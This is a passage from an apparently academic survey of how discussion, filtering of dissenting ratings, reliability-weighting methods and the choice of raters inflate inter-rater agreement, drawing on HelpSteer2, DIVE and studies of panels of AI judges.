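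The raters may still have learned the task. The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the first batch probably did not contain seven times as much hate speech as the fourth. The guidelines excluded attacks on institutions such as the army, and some raters may have flagged these until somebody explained the rule. They may also have adopted the facilitator's view of what counts as demeaning, which the guidelines could not settle in every case. The same facilitator trained all four pairs, so even agreement between pairs would not rule this out. No group practised without the calls. After the fourth day, each remaining post went to a single rater, so there was no way to check whether the shared standard lasted.

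### When discussion improves labels

The strongest reason to let raters talk is that some often know things the others don't. Nkemelu and colleagues observed that sometimes only a fraction of their raters knew the history behind a hateful post. A majority vote discards what the one informed rater knows, as it would have with the slur. Raters who discuss an item can also catch a misread sentence or a skipped word, which brings their labels closer to what each would have said with full attention.

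In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disagreements crowd workers could resolve through discussion, using one fairly objective text task and one subjective task. Whether workers settled a case depended on how much they had disagreed at first and why, and on the amount and quality of the discussion. The results also supported earlier findings that exchanging arguments can make answers more accurate. If one worker has misread a sentence, another can point out the mistake. If they understand a joke in the same way but disagree about whether it is offensive, they may have nothing left to explain, and requiring them to agree will produce a label without resolving the disagreement.

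That makes enforced consensus a poor choice for contested items. A project can hold the discussion and still let each rater submit a separate final answer, so that raters can correct slips without having to give up their differences of opinion. ToxiREX came close to this when it reviewed its own disagreements and accepted some conflicting answers as equally valid.

### Telling persuasion from conformity

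A project can't separate these effects without independent first answers, so it should store each rater's label before anyone sees another label, and keep it alongside the final one. This preserves the original disagreement and may also make raters less likely to give way, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

With both sets of labels, the project can see who moves towards whom. Suppose five raters are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and make their mistakes independently. When they split three to two, the majority will be right 80% of the time, so the minority would win one split in five if discussion always led to the right answer. If the minority never wins, the discussion is probably just reproducing the majority vote. If the final label nearly always matches the senior rater's first answer, even when that rater started in the minority, status is a likely cause. The senior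 rater might also be more accurate, which the project can check on items with known answers. For contested items, there is no correct rate at which minorities should win.

If discussion has changed a rater's mind, the rater should also give the new answer in private. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked students at Pennsylvania State University whether the university should have fired its football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Students in the discussion condition spent 30 to 45 minutes in a group that was united against their view. The researchers compared students' private opinions before and after the discussion with what they said in the group, to separate those who only went along from those who changed their minds. They attribute a change in 33% of these students to information delivered socially,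 in 10% to social pressure alone and in 10% to information alone. These percentages are rough because the condition had only 34 students, so 10% is about three people.

A labelling project can test whether discussion persuaded raters by asking them again some weeks later without showing them the group's decision, though they may remember it. New items that raise the same issue are a better test. A rater who learned what the slur means should recognise it in another comment, while one who only gave way has no reason to label that comment differently from how they would have before the discussion. But if the discussion set a rule, raters may apply it to new items without believing it. Techniques for collecting private answers are more informative in that case.

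Finally, the project can record whether anyone offered a new reason before the labels changed. Notes from the discussion are better evidence of this than raters' own accounts of why they changed. Asch's students said that expecting a comparison with the majority had not affected their written answers, but he gave this little weight because people tended to underestimate how much the circumstances had affected them. In the notes, "The rest of us marked it harmless" gives the fifth rater no new information, but when she points out the slur, she gives her colleagues a reason they can check.

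## Filters that remove dissenting raters and contested items

A project can raise agreement after rating ends by deleting ratings that do not match. The rules for doing this, called *filters*, can remove raters who often disagree with the others, single ratings that differ from the rest, or whole items on which the ratings differ too much. Projects use filters because they also remove mistakes.

### How much agreement a filter can create

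As in the earlier example, if 70% of raters hold one view on contested yes-or-no items and 30% hold the other, two raters agree on only 58% of those items. If the project removes everyone in the minority, the remaining raters agree on 100%, although nobody has changed their mind.

More often, a project sets a minimum for how often each rater must match the others. This can remove careful dissenters before careless raters. Suppose a fifth of all items are contested, with the same 70–30 split, and a typical rater makes an accidental error on 5% of items. At that error rate, a rater in the majority will match a typical colleague on about 86% of all items, and a rater in the minority on about 79%. A careless majority rater who makes errors on 12% of items will match on about 80%, so a project that removes the lowest-scoring raters first will remove the dissenter before the careless rater.

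Dropping individual ratings can produce agreement even when raters answer at random. If five raters toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question, at least three will give the same answer. A project that keeps the three ratings most in agreement will therefore have unanimous ratings on every item, whereas three coin-tossing raters without a filter would all agree only a quarter of the time. On a five-point scale with random scores, at least three of five raters match exactly on 29% of items (905 of the 3,125 possible combinations), compared with 4% for three raters without a filter.

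Projects that use rating scales often report a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two scores. The next table shows its value when every rater picks one of five scores at random.

| What the project does | Items dropped | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Uses three raters and no filter | None | 0 |
| Uses three raters and drops items whose scores differ by more than two points | 48% | 0.50 |
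| Adds two raters where the first three differ by more than two points, then keeps the closest three scores | None | 0.67 |
| Uses five raters for every item and keeps the closest three scores | None | 0.82 |

On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.82 counts as almost perfect agreement, but these scores contain no information about the items. Dropping items whose three remaining scores differ by more than two points would not help in the last case. Among any five scores on a five-point scale, at least three fall between 1 and 3 or at least three fall between 3 and 5, so the closest three never differ by more than two points and no item would be dropped.

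Readers can't simply subtract the figures in the table from a published coefficient, because real raters do respond to the item, and a filter deletes less when they already agree. But after such a filter, a kappa of 0 no longer corresponds to chance, and the usual cutoffs, which had little meaning before, become meaningless.

### The HelpSteer2 dataset

NVIDIA filtered out dissenting ratings when it built HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). A vendor, Scale AI, engaged about 1,000 raters in the United States, who scored two chatbot answers to each prompt on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the project kept the three ratings that agreed most closely.

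The vendor then had people review each rating at least twice. It removed ratings from people whom it considered "untrusted" or whose agreement with others was consistently low. Finally, the project dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, the vendor and the research team excluded about half of all the ratings.

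| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and filtering | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After also dropping samples | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The rise in weighted kappa from 0.465 to 0.706 does not measure the effect of filtering alone, because the project also clarified its guidelines during the same period. Raters learned, for example, how to judge helpfulness when a prompt was unclear. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, so if each had either three or five, only about a fifth had five. But the first three raters disagreed most on those samples, and deleting two of the five ratings can change kappa a lot.

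The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 is easier to interpret, because it came from dropping samples. Kappa for correctness, which was closely correlated with helpfulness, rose by a similar amount, but kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreement in the dropped samples, dropping them should have noticeably raised agreement on complexity and verbosity too. The raters seem to have disagreed mostly about what makes an answer helpful.

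The rules with published thresholds also explain less than half of the exclusions. Keeping three ratings per sample, out of an average of 3.41, and then dropping a tenth of the samples would remove about a fifth of all ratings. The vendor presumably excluded the rest through its reviews and removals of raters, where outsiders are least able to tell whether a deleted rating was a mistake or a dissenting opinion.

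A companion dataset shows the effect of filters more clearly. Raters in the same project also judged which of the two answers was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) calculated weighted kappa for one set of these ratings at each filtering step, so changes in the guidelines cannot explain the increase in agreement.

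| Step | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest ratings, then drop the 10% of pairs where these differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
| Also drop pairs with an average preference that rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. This is true by construction, because the filter deletes whatever agrees least. The last step, which affected 22% of the samples, also removed close calls. If two raters slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the average rounded to zero and the project excluded the pair from training. The whole rise from 0.489 to 0.878 is artificial agreement, because it depends on which ratings the project kept, although some of the deleted ratings were surely mistakes.

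NVIDIA used the three-closest rule again for a larger dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It has 40,476 samples, and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Weighted kappa was 0.890, which the paper attributes to strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming raters, and the deletion of outliers and high-disagreement samples. Because kappa was calculated after all three steps, it does not show how much each contributed, but in the companion dataset to HelpSteer2, deletion alone raised moderate agreement to almost the same level.

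### What the deleted ratings contained

HelpSteer2 acknowledges that raters may differ because of individual preferences, not only because they misunderstood the task, so filtering could remove opinions. It uses the two-point threshold as a compromise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later examined the individual ratings, including those for samples missing from the public dataset.

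Of about 12,000 pairs of answers, 24% had *diverging preferences*, meaning that raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. On 15% of all pairs, raters favoured opposite answers by at least two points each. Three of the researchers read 50 of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | Share of diverging pairs |
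|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 44% |
| Formatting | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 22% |
| Unclear prompt | 22% |

In one pair, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what a database server does, and the other began to imitate one. A rater could reasonably prefer either, and the prompt doesn't make clear which one the user wanted.

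Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. The sample is small enough that 24% represents 12 pairs, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa 0.58). They also had to infer the causes from the answers, so a rater who did not finish reading a long answer may look like someone who prefers short ones. Still, errors would have to be much more common than this count suggests to account for most of the disagreement.

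*HelpSteer3-Preference* gives two possible reasons for dropping high-disagreement samples: the task was "overly subjective", or raters missed something important. Dropping a sample removes a mistake if raters missed something. But if the task was subjective, dropping the sample removes evidence that people want different things, and the reward model will still have to score answers like the dropped ones when developers use it to train a chatbot.

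Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score such pairs. A model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly favoured opposite answers. A chatbot trained with these scores would therefore be rewarded almost as much for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that nearly everyone prefers.

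Keeping the dissenting ratings was not enough to solve this. The researchers also trained models on every individual rating and tested whether a small gap between scores indicated a contested pair. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, these models reached only 0.48 to 0.49, about the same as models trained on aggregated labels. A model that predicted the distribution of ratings across the five points reached 0.65. A team that wants its reward model to reflect disagreement therefore has to keep the ratings and also change the training method.

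### Dropping items because they are subjective

Other projects remove contested items because the task is subjective, although subjectivity ought to make them most cautious about doing so. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 1,050 explanations for a model that predicts whether a football shot will score. Five people rated how well each explanation matched the way they would explain the prediction. Because the task was subjective and some explanations received scores as far apart as 1 and 5, the researchers dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25. This removed almost a third of the explanations, leaving 718.

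They then used the remaining explanations to test a system that rejects explanations people would find poor. It separated good explanations from poor ones with a score of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result applies to explanations on which people broadly agreed, so it is little evidence of how the system would perform on the other third, which would satisfy some users and not others. Those are probably the hardest cases for a system meant to predict users' reactions.

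Wide disagreement is not good evidence that raters were careless. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), people scored AI-generated videos for whether objects, liquids and shadows behaved realistically. When the videos were grouped by how much raters disagreed, about 30% fell into the most contested group, and raters spent longer on those videos than on any others. If rushed work had caused the disagreement, one would expect them to have spent less time on those videos.

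### Methods that estimate who is reliable

Some statistical methods give unreliable raters less weight instead of deleting their ratings. Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known of these in 1979, to estimate the error rates of several clinicians when nobody knows the correct answers. A common version starts by using the majority answer to each item as the provisional correct answer. It then calculates each rater's error rate against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on raters who made fewer "errors", and repeats both steps until the results settle.

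This method works well when raters disagree because some of them are guessing, but when a consistent minority holds a different view, it counts that view as error. In the earlier pool, a fifth of items are contested and everyone slips on 5% of items. If all the raters label the same large batch, the majority's raters will match the estimated answers on 95% of items and the minority's on 77%. In a simple version of the method, a rater with accuracy *p* gets a voting weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 2.94 for a majority rater and 1.21 for a minority rater.

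Suppose the project uses these weights for new contested items with five raters each. By chance, an item may go to three minority raters and two majority raters. The minority's answer would win an ordinary vote by three to two, but the majority's answer would win the weighted vote by 5.9 to 3.6. Ignoring slips, the minority would win about 16% of contested items in an ordinary vote and only 3% in a weighted one.

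If the whole batch is contested, the minority raters match the estimated answers only 5% of the time, and their weight becomes −2.94. A minority rater's vote for one answer then counts as strong evidence for the other.

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that on each item a rater either gives the correct answer or ignores the item and picks a label out of habit. It does not allow for a rater who reads an item carefully and reaches another conclusion, so consistent dissent lowers the estimate of how often that rater is trying.

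These methods can be valuable for items with one correct answer, though, as Klie and colleagues found, few text datasets report using them.

### Who fails attention checks

An *attention check* avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of an item. The project might hide an instruction in a long question telling people to tick a particular box, then exclude those who miss it. But people who fail such checks may differ from the rest in other ways.

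In *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) found that passing attention checks was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, so excluding everyone who fails makes a survey less representative. In *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, Alvarez and colleagues (2019) found that inattention was more common among young and less educated people. Inattentive respondents also answered faster and less consistently, so the checks were detecting a real problem.

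Excluding raters who fail the checks probably has little effect on agreement unless failure is closely related to people's views. Suppose 60% of a pool hold one view and 40% the other, and the checks exclude 10% of the first group but 30% of the second. The majority grows from 60% to about 66%, and agreement between two raters on contested items rises from 52% to 55%. This distortion is minor compared with that from deleting ratings for disagreement, and removing people who click at random is usually worth it. The shift matters more if the project later reports the 66% as the share of people who hold the view.

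A single check is also a crude measure of attention, since an attentive person can miss one instruction and an inattentive person can pass by luck. Berinsky and colleagues recommend using several checks and showing results at different levels of attention instead of excluding everyone who fails. A labelling project could similarly report agreement with and without the raters it suspects of inattention.

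Some tests that look like attention checks depend on raters' opinions. Stradiotti and colleagues kept 149 of 175 participants after all exclusions. They removed people who failed attention checks or gave every explanation the same score, as well as two who never marked any part of an explanation as wrong. Those two may have been careless or may have found nothing to object to.

### Removing raters for carelessness instead of dissent

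PhyGround tried to avoid penalising unusual opinions. Its 459 raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on several questions, and Lin and colleagues looked for four warning signs:

- The rater gave almost the same score to everything.
- The rater gave identical scores to all the questions about a video, even if the scores varied between videos.
- The rater's scores were on average more than 1.8 points away from those of other people who had rated the same videos.
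- The rater submitted scores very quickly or never played the videos.

Honest raters can be stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, so disagreeing with other raters led to removal only when there was another warning sign, such as not having played the videos. Constant scores were the most common reason for removal. The process excluded 107 raters, leaving 352.

Disagreement could still affect who was removed, because working quickly was not normally enough by itself. Of two raters who worked equally fast, the project could remove the one who disagreed with the others and keep the one who agreed. But a careful dissenter who spent a normal amount of time on each video was safe, whereas a simple agreement cutoff could have removed them.

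Removing the raters changed the average scores of the video-generating models slightly, by about 0.06 points. This was roughly twice the change when Lin and colleagues removed a similar share of raters at random, so the excluded raters had scored differently from the rest. That doesn't show that they held a minority view about physics, since the same difference would be expected if many of them gave every video the same score.

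A project also has to check for missing answers before it treats a low agreement score as dissent. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) examined the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant named at least one emotion for 1,593 passages and another for only 184. If the comparison covers the whole book, most of their apparent disagreement comes from blanks. The guidelines had a separate option for "no emotion", so a blank did not mean the assistant found none. Removing the blanks would raise agreement without suppressing anyone's interpretation.

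A project can also keep all its raters. In *CEI* (2026), Chun, Sussman and colleagues asked students to name the emotion behind remarks such as "That's certainly one approach". Three students labelled each of 300 scenes, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the kind of remark. The researchers flagged 2.6% of the labels for problems such as implausible speed, but they kept every rater and published all the individual labels. They think the low agreement reflects several valid readings of such remarks.

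Chun and colleagues' evidence for this is weak, though they may be right. In 94 scenes, all three students chose different emotions, but in 38 of these they agreed on whether the feeling was positive, negative or neutral. Chun and colleagues argue that random disagreement would not produce this pattern. But in 34 of the 38 they agreed it was negative, and most of the scenes were unpleasant. If 70% of all readings were negative, three unrelated readings would all be negative about a third of the time, close to the 36% observed (34 of 94). The students were doing a graded assignment, had no practice round with feedback, and typically spent about a minute on each scene.

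Without filtering, a dataset keeps careless answers along with real differences of opinion. Publishing the individual labels at least lets others try to separate the two. Showing raters some of the same scenes again would help more than re-examining kappa.

### Whether filtering improves reward models

The strongest argument for filtering is that reward models seem to learn more from cleaner data. When Wang and colleagues trained the same language model on each of four public datasets, the version trained on HelpSteer2 did best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

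| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2) | 66.1% |

HelpSteer2 achieved this with about 10,000 pairs of answers, roughly a tenth as many as some other datasets. Its predecessor used a single rater per answer. Errors are especially harmful in a small dataset, where a model has few other examples to outweigh them, so it makes sense that careful checking would help.

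But the datasets differ in more than filtering. HelpSteer2 also had clearer guidelines, different prompts, and answers from stronger and more varied chatbots, any of which could have improved the result. RewardBench also treats one answer in each pair as correct, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for being overconfident about contested pairs. Such a model may even score higher if its training data contained only clear preferences.

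Zhang and colleagues made a closer comparison using the HelpSteer2 ratings. They trained one reward model on aggregated labels and another on every individual rating, then tested how often each predicted the preferences of individual raters on 500 new pairs. The first scored 68.3% and the second 67.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a test of that size. A model that also predicted how much raters would vary scored 68.4%. These experiments used a fairly small language model and tested aggregation, not the removal of unreliable raters, but they suggest that a project can keep dissenting ratings without making its reward model noticeably worse at predicting what people prefer.

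Removing ratings is much easier to justify when there is evidence of carelessness than when there is only disagreement. Scores from a rater who never played the videos contain no information about them. But ratings from someone who prefers short answers reflect what some users want, and a project needs a reason other than a higher kappa to delete them.

A project can calculate agreement before and after each filter, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did, and report how many raters, ratings and items it removed and why. Without those figures, a reader who sees a kappa of 0.88 cannot know that it was 0.49 before filtering. If the project also keeps the removed ratings, other researchers can test whether those ratings look more like mistakes or opinions.

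## How the choice of raters fixes the answer

If everyone a project recruits sees the items the same way, the raters will agree without any rules, suggestions, pressure or filters, and there will be no dissenting ratings to delete.

Suppose two groups of readers disagree about 100 comments. On each comment, 90% of one group give one answer and 90% of the other give the opposite answer. Overall, each group answers yes half the time. If a project recruits from only one group, two raters will agree on 82% of comments, for a kappa of 0.64. If it recruits equally from both, they will agree on 50%, for a kappa of 0. Two projects with five raters per comment, each recruiting from a different group, would report the same kappa of 0.64 but publish opposite labels for about 98 of the 100 comments. In the variance model, a view that the whole pool shares counts towards *d*.

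### Who ends up in the pool

A person's view gets into a dataset only if the project reaches them, they qualify, they can use the labelling tool, and they stay. Small imbalances at these four stages multiply. Suppose the public is evenly split on contested items, and people with one view are 1.5 times as likely as the others to pass each stage. They will make up about 84% of the final pool, and agreement between two raters on those items will rise from 50% to 72%.

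Pastor and Oostdijk, who studied arguments with unstated premises, describe all four points in unusual detail. They recruited raters through a university and among volunteers. Candidates needed full professional English and a pass on a screening task. The raters worked on a website, downloading and uploading their batches as spreadsheets. Most found more than two hours of labelling a day excruciating, and two of the five cut back to part of the dataset. The team, including two people who reviewed the labels, was Dutch, French, Iranian and Chinese, while some of the tweets were about British parties or American vaccine policy.

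Deliberate efforts to recruit a mixed pool can also fall short. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) used a preliminary survey on Mechanical Turk to find racially and politically diverse raters in the United States, but its main pool was still 85% White, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by two to one. Language excludes people too. HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training reward models, contains only English comparisons, so only people who read English could have contributed.

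### One set of guidelines, three teams

Pastor and Oostdijk's raters labelled each tweet as having an unstated premise, an unstated conclusion or neither. Because some raters reduced their involvement, different teams of three labelled different batches of about 185 tweets under the same guidelines.

| Team | Krippendorff's alpha in each batch | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 | 0.693, 0.753 | 86–91% |
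| Raters 2, 3 and 4 | 0.324, 0.381, 0.544 | 73–81% |
| Raters 3, 4 and 5 | 0.218, 0.280 | 52–57% |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that agreement depended more on who was in the team than on which tweets were in the batch. The table alone does not prove this, because each team had different tweets, and alpha varied by 0.22 between the batches of a single team. But all five raters also labelled a shared set of 186 tweets. On these, raters 1, 2 and 3 agreed closely with one another, with kappa reaching 0.80 for one pair, while raters 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest. The content of the tweets cannot explain this difference, because all five raters labelled the same ones.

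If raters 4 and 5 had failed the screening task, the project might have reported an alpha of about 0.7 and credited its guidelines for the agreement. The coefficient does not show whether raters 1, 2 and 3 understood the task better or just tended to interpret things in similar ways.

### Beliefs and ratings of racism

Sap and colleagues tested which characteristics of raters correlate with their judgements. In their main study, 641 people scored 15 posts from 1 to 5 for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The table shows how raters' average scores for those five posts correlated with their beliefs.

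| Rater's beliefs | Correlation with "offensive" | Correlation with "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Denies racial inequality or resents minorities | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.37 | −0.44 |

The rater's race mattered much less. Black raters found the posts slightly more offensive than White raters did (3.85 against 3.59), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. As a rough comparison based on squared correlations, the measure of racist beliefs accounts for about 26% of the variance between raters in offensiveness scores, and race for about 1%. The figure for race is low partly because only 13% of the pool was Black.

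Some of the link between beliefs and ratings is expected, because the two partly measure the same thing. One of the five posts plays down anti-Black racism, and the belief scale measures the denial of racial inequality, so people who agree with the scale will tend to agree with the post. Rating the posts first may also have influenced how people answered the questions about beliefs. But the overlap is the important result for a labelling project, because raters who decide whether such a post is racist are partly reporting their own politics, and a pool with similar politics will agree.

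More conservative raters were also more likely to find posts in African American English offensive. The same pool of raters can therefore be lenient about prejudice and strict about dialect, so a project could not correct for both by raising or lowering its threshold for "offensive" for all posts.

These differences can carry over into software. Sap and colleagues compared their raters with PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. Its ratings of anti-Black posts were closer to those of raters who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of other raters.

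### Safety ratings by demographic group

Developers also ask people whether an AI's output is safe. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues built a dataset called DIVE to find out how much the answer depends on who is asked (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025). They recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts, and each image received about 32 ratings. Overall agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers had preferred images that divided earlier raters.

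The average differences between groups were small. If one Black and one White rater judged the same image, the chance that the Black rater found it more harmful was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The chance was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. For example, the youngest Black raters agreed with each other nearly 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else.

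Rastogi and colleagues tested whether such differences would change a project's decisions by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted an image only if the two panels disagreed about its safety in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images that might show bias or stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed, or about 6%. The share is small, but a company that hired only from the other groups would tend to miss the same images every time.

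Shared training can also make a pool of raters uniform. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images, and their majority called 24% of them unsafe. Of the images that the 637 untrained raters considered unsafe, the trained raters missed many that might show bias and fewer that were violent or sexually explicit. Nobody recorded the trained raters' demographics, so the difference could come from the policy or from the people.

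Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part covers 990 conversations, with 173 raters from the United States and India and about 72 responses to each question. The smaller part, DICES-350, shows how overall agreement can hide one group's view. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, drew panels of three human ratings and replaced one with an AI judge's rating. The judge passed if disagreement did not rise by more than about 10%. Four AI judges passed when the panels came from the whole pool, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups tested separately. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

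A failure means only that the test could not rule out a larger rise in disagreement, possibly because the data were noisy. All three failures also involve the same Latinx ratings, so they are not independent evidence. Still, the result for the whole pool showed no sign of a possible problem.

A developer can also choose whose ratings count after collecting them. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics, and the software repeatedly fills those seats with matching raters, predicts their votes and combines the results into one verdict. Practitioners who composed their own juries changed about 14% of the toxicity decisions. The jurors' votes are only predictions, and the method cannot give a seat to people who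 never rated anything. But every labelling project makes the same choice when it recruits raters, usually without stating it.

### Differences within countries

A company that hires raters in several countries could still miss much of the variety in its users' preferences if each office recruits one kind of person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that describe much of the difference in values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Participants' choices varied widely within every country.

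Their method probably exaggerates the variety. Each participant saw 20 requests, about seven of which would have concerned a given dimension if the two dimensions were equally common. If someone chose at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular answer for each of those seven, their average score would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some people will therefore have appeared traditional or secular by chance.

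The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the side of secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores were within the models' range on both dimensions. Unlike the spread among people, a shift in one direction by all 21 models is hard to attribute to chance.

This uniformity can make even a varied pool of raters agree. In an example from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on the user's faith, and others a secular one. If the models produce only secular answers, religious and secular raters can agree on which is kinder or clearer, and their ratings won't record that they wanted different things. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. Asking the model to write four answers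 that represent diverse values raised this to 60%.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used such varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides on a single prompt. The researchers hired the raters through a data-labelling platform, so they are not representative samples, unlike the survey's participants. Only 2,215 belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

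### What demographic categories miss

A rater's demographic group is often little help in predicting that person's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained models to predict how individual raters would judge toxic content. Adding the raters' demographics did not significantly improve the predictions. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

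This result and the group differences in DIVE can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a characteristic that is nearly useless for predicting one person's answer can still decide the final label. Suppose 60% of women and 45% of men consider a comment toxic. If half the pool is women, the best guess for a rater of unknown gender is "toxic", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the gender raises this to only 57.5%. But a majority vote magnifies the difference between the groups. A panel of 25 women would label the comment toxic about 85% of the time, and a panel of 25 men about 31%.

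In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that the effect of demographics depends on the task, and is more visible in ratings of toxicity than in judgments of whether two words have similar meanings. In ratings of offensiveness, moral values mattered more than where people came from. Raters also contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks, and no description of a person can predict that inconsistency.

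Recruiting by demographic category does not guarantee a range of opinions. A project could hire equal numbers of men and women from five ethnic groups, all of them young graduates who dislike censorship, and get close agreement about which posts to leave up. People with similar backgrounds may also disagree. Pastor and Oostdijk's raters all had advanced English, attended the same training sessions and mostly came from academic backgrounds, yet one team of three had an alpha of 0.218.

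A project can instead group raters by how they label. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate kappa for each pair of raters on the items both labelled, then cluster the raters who agree with one another. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this divided 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. The method needs only anonymous rater IDs. However, the researchers fix the number of clusters in advance, so the method would produce three groups even if the raters differed only by random slips. It also cannot reveal an opinion that nobody in the pool holds.

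### Panels of AI judges

Many projects now use language models to compare answers or check labels, often combining several models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Such a panel is also a pool of raters, and its models may have been trained on much the same text and in similar ways.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors overlapped so much that their average was only as precise as that of about 2.2 judges with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1%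 of the time.

Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different developers did not solve the problem either, because their errors were only slightly less similar than those of models from the same developer. The pair with the most similar errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

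Differences of opinion account for some of these "errors", but they are not the main explanation. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 another, nine models that choose the minority answer all count as wrong. Yet even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This is probably too high, because Kohli draws labels at random from the combined 100 and treats the raters as interchangeable. The estimate therefore leaves out the similarity between people with the same background, which makes a human pool uniform.

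Kohli cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

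Hossain and colleagues' own results with newer models fit this pattern. Their judges had to pick the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Independent votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93% |
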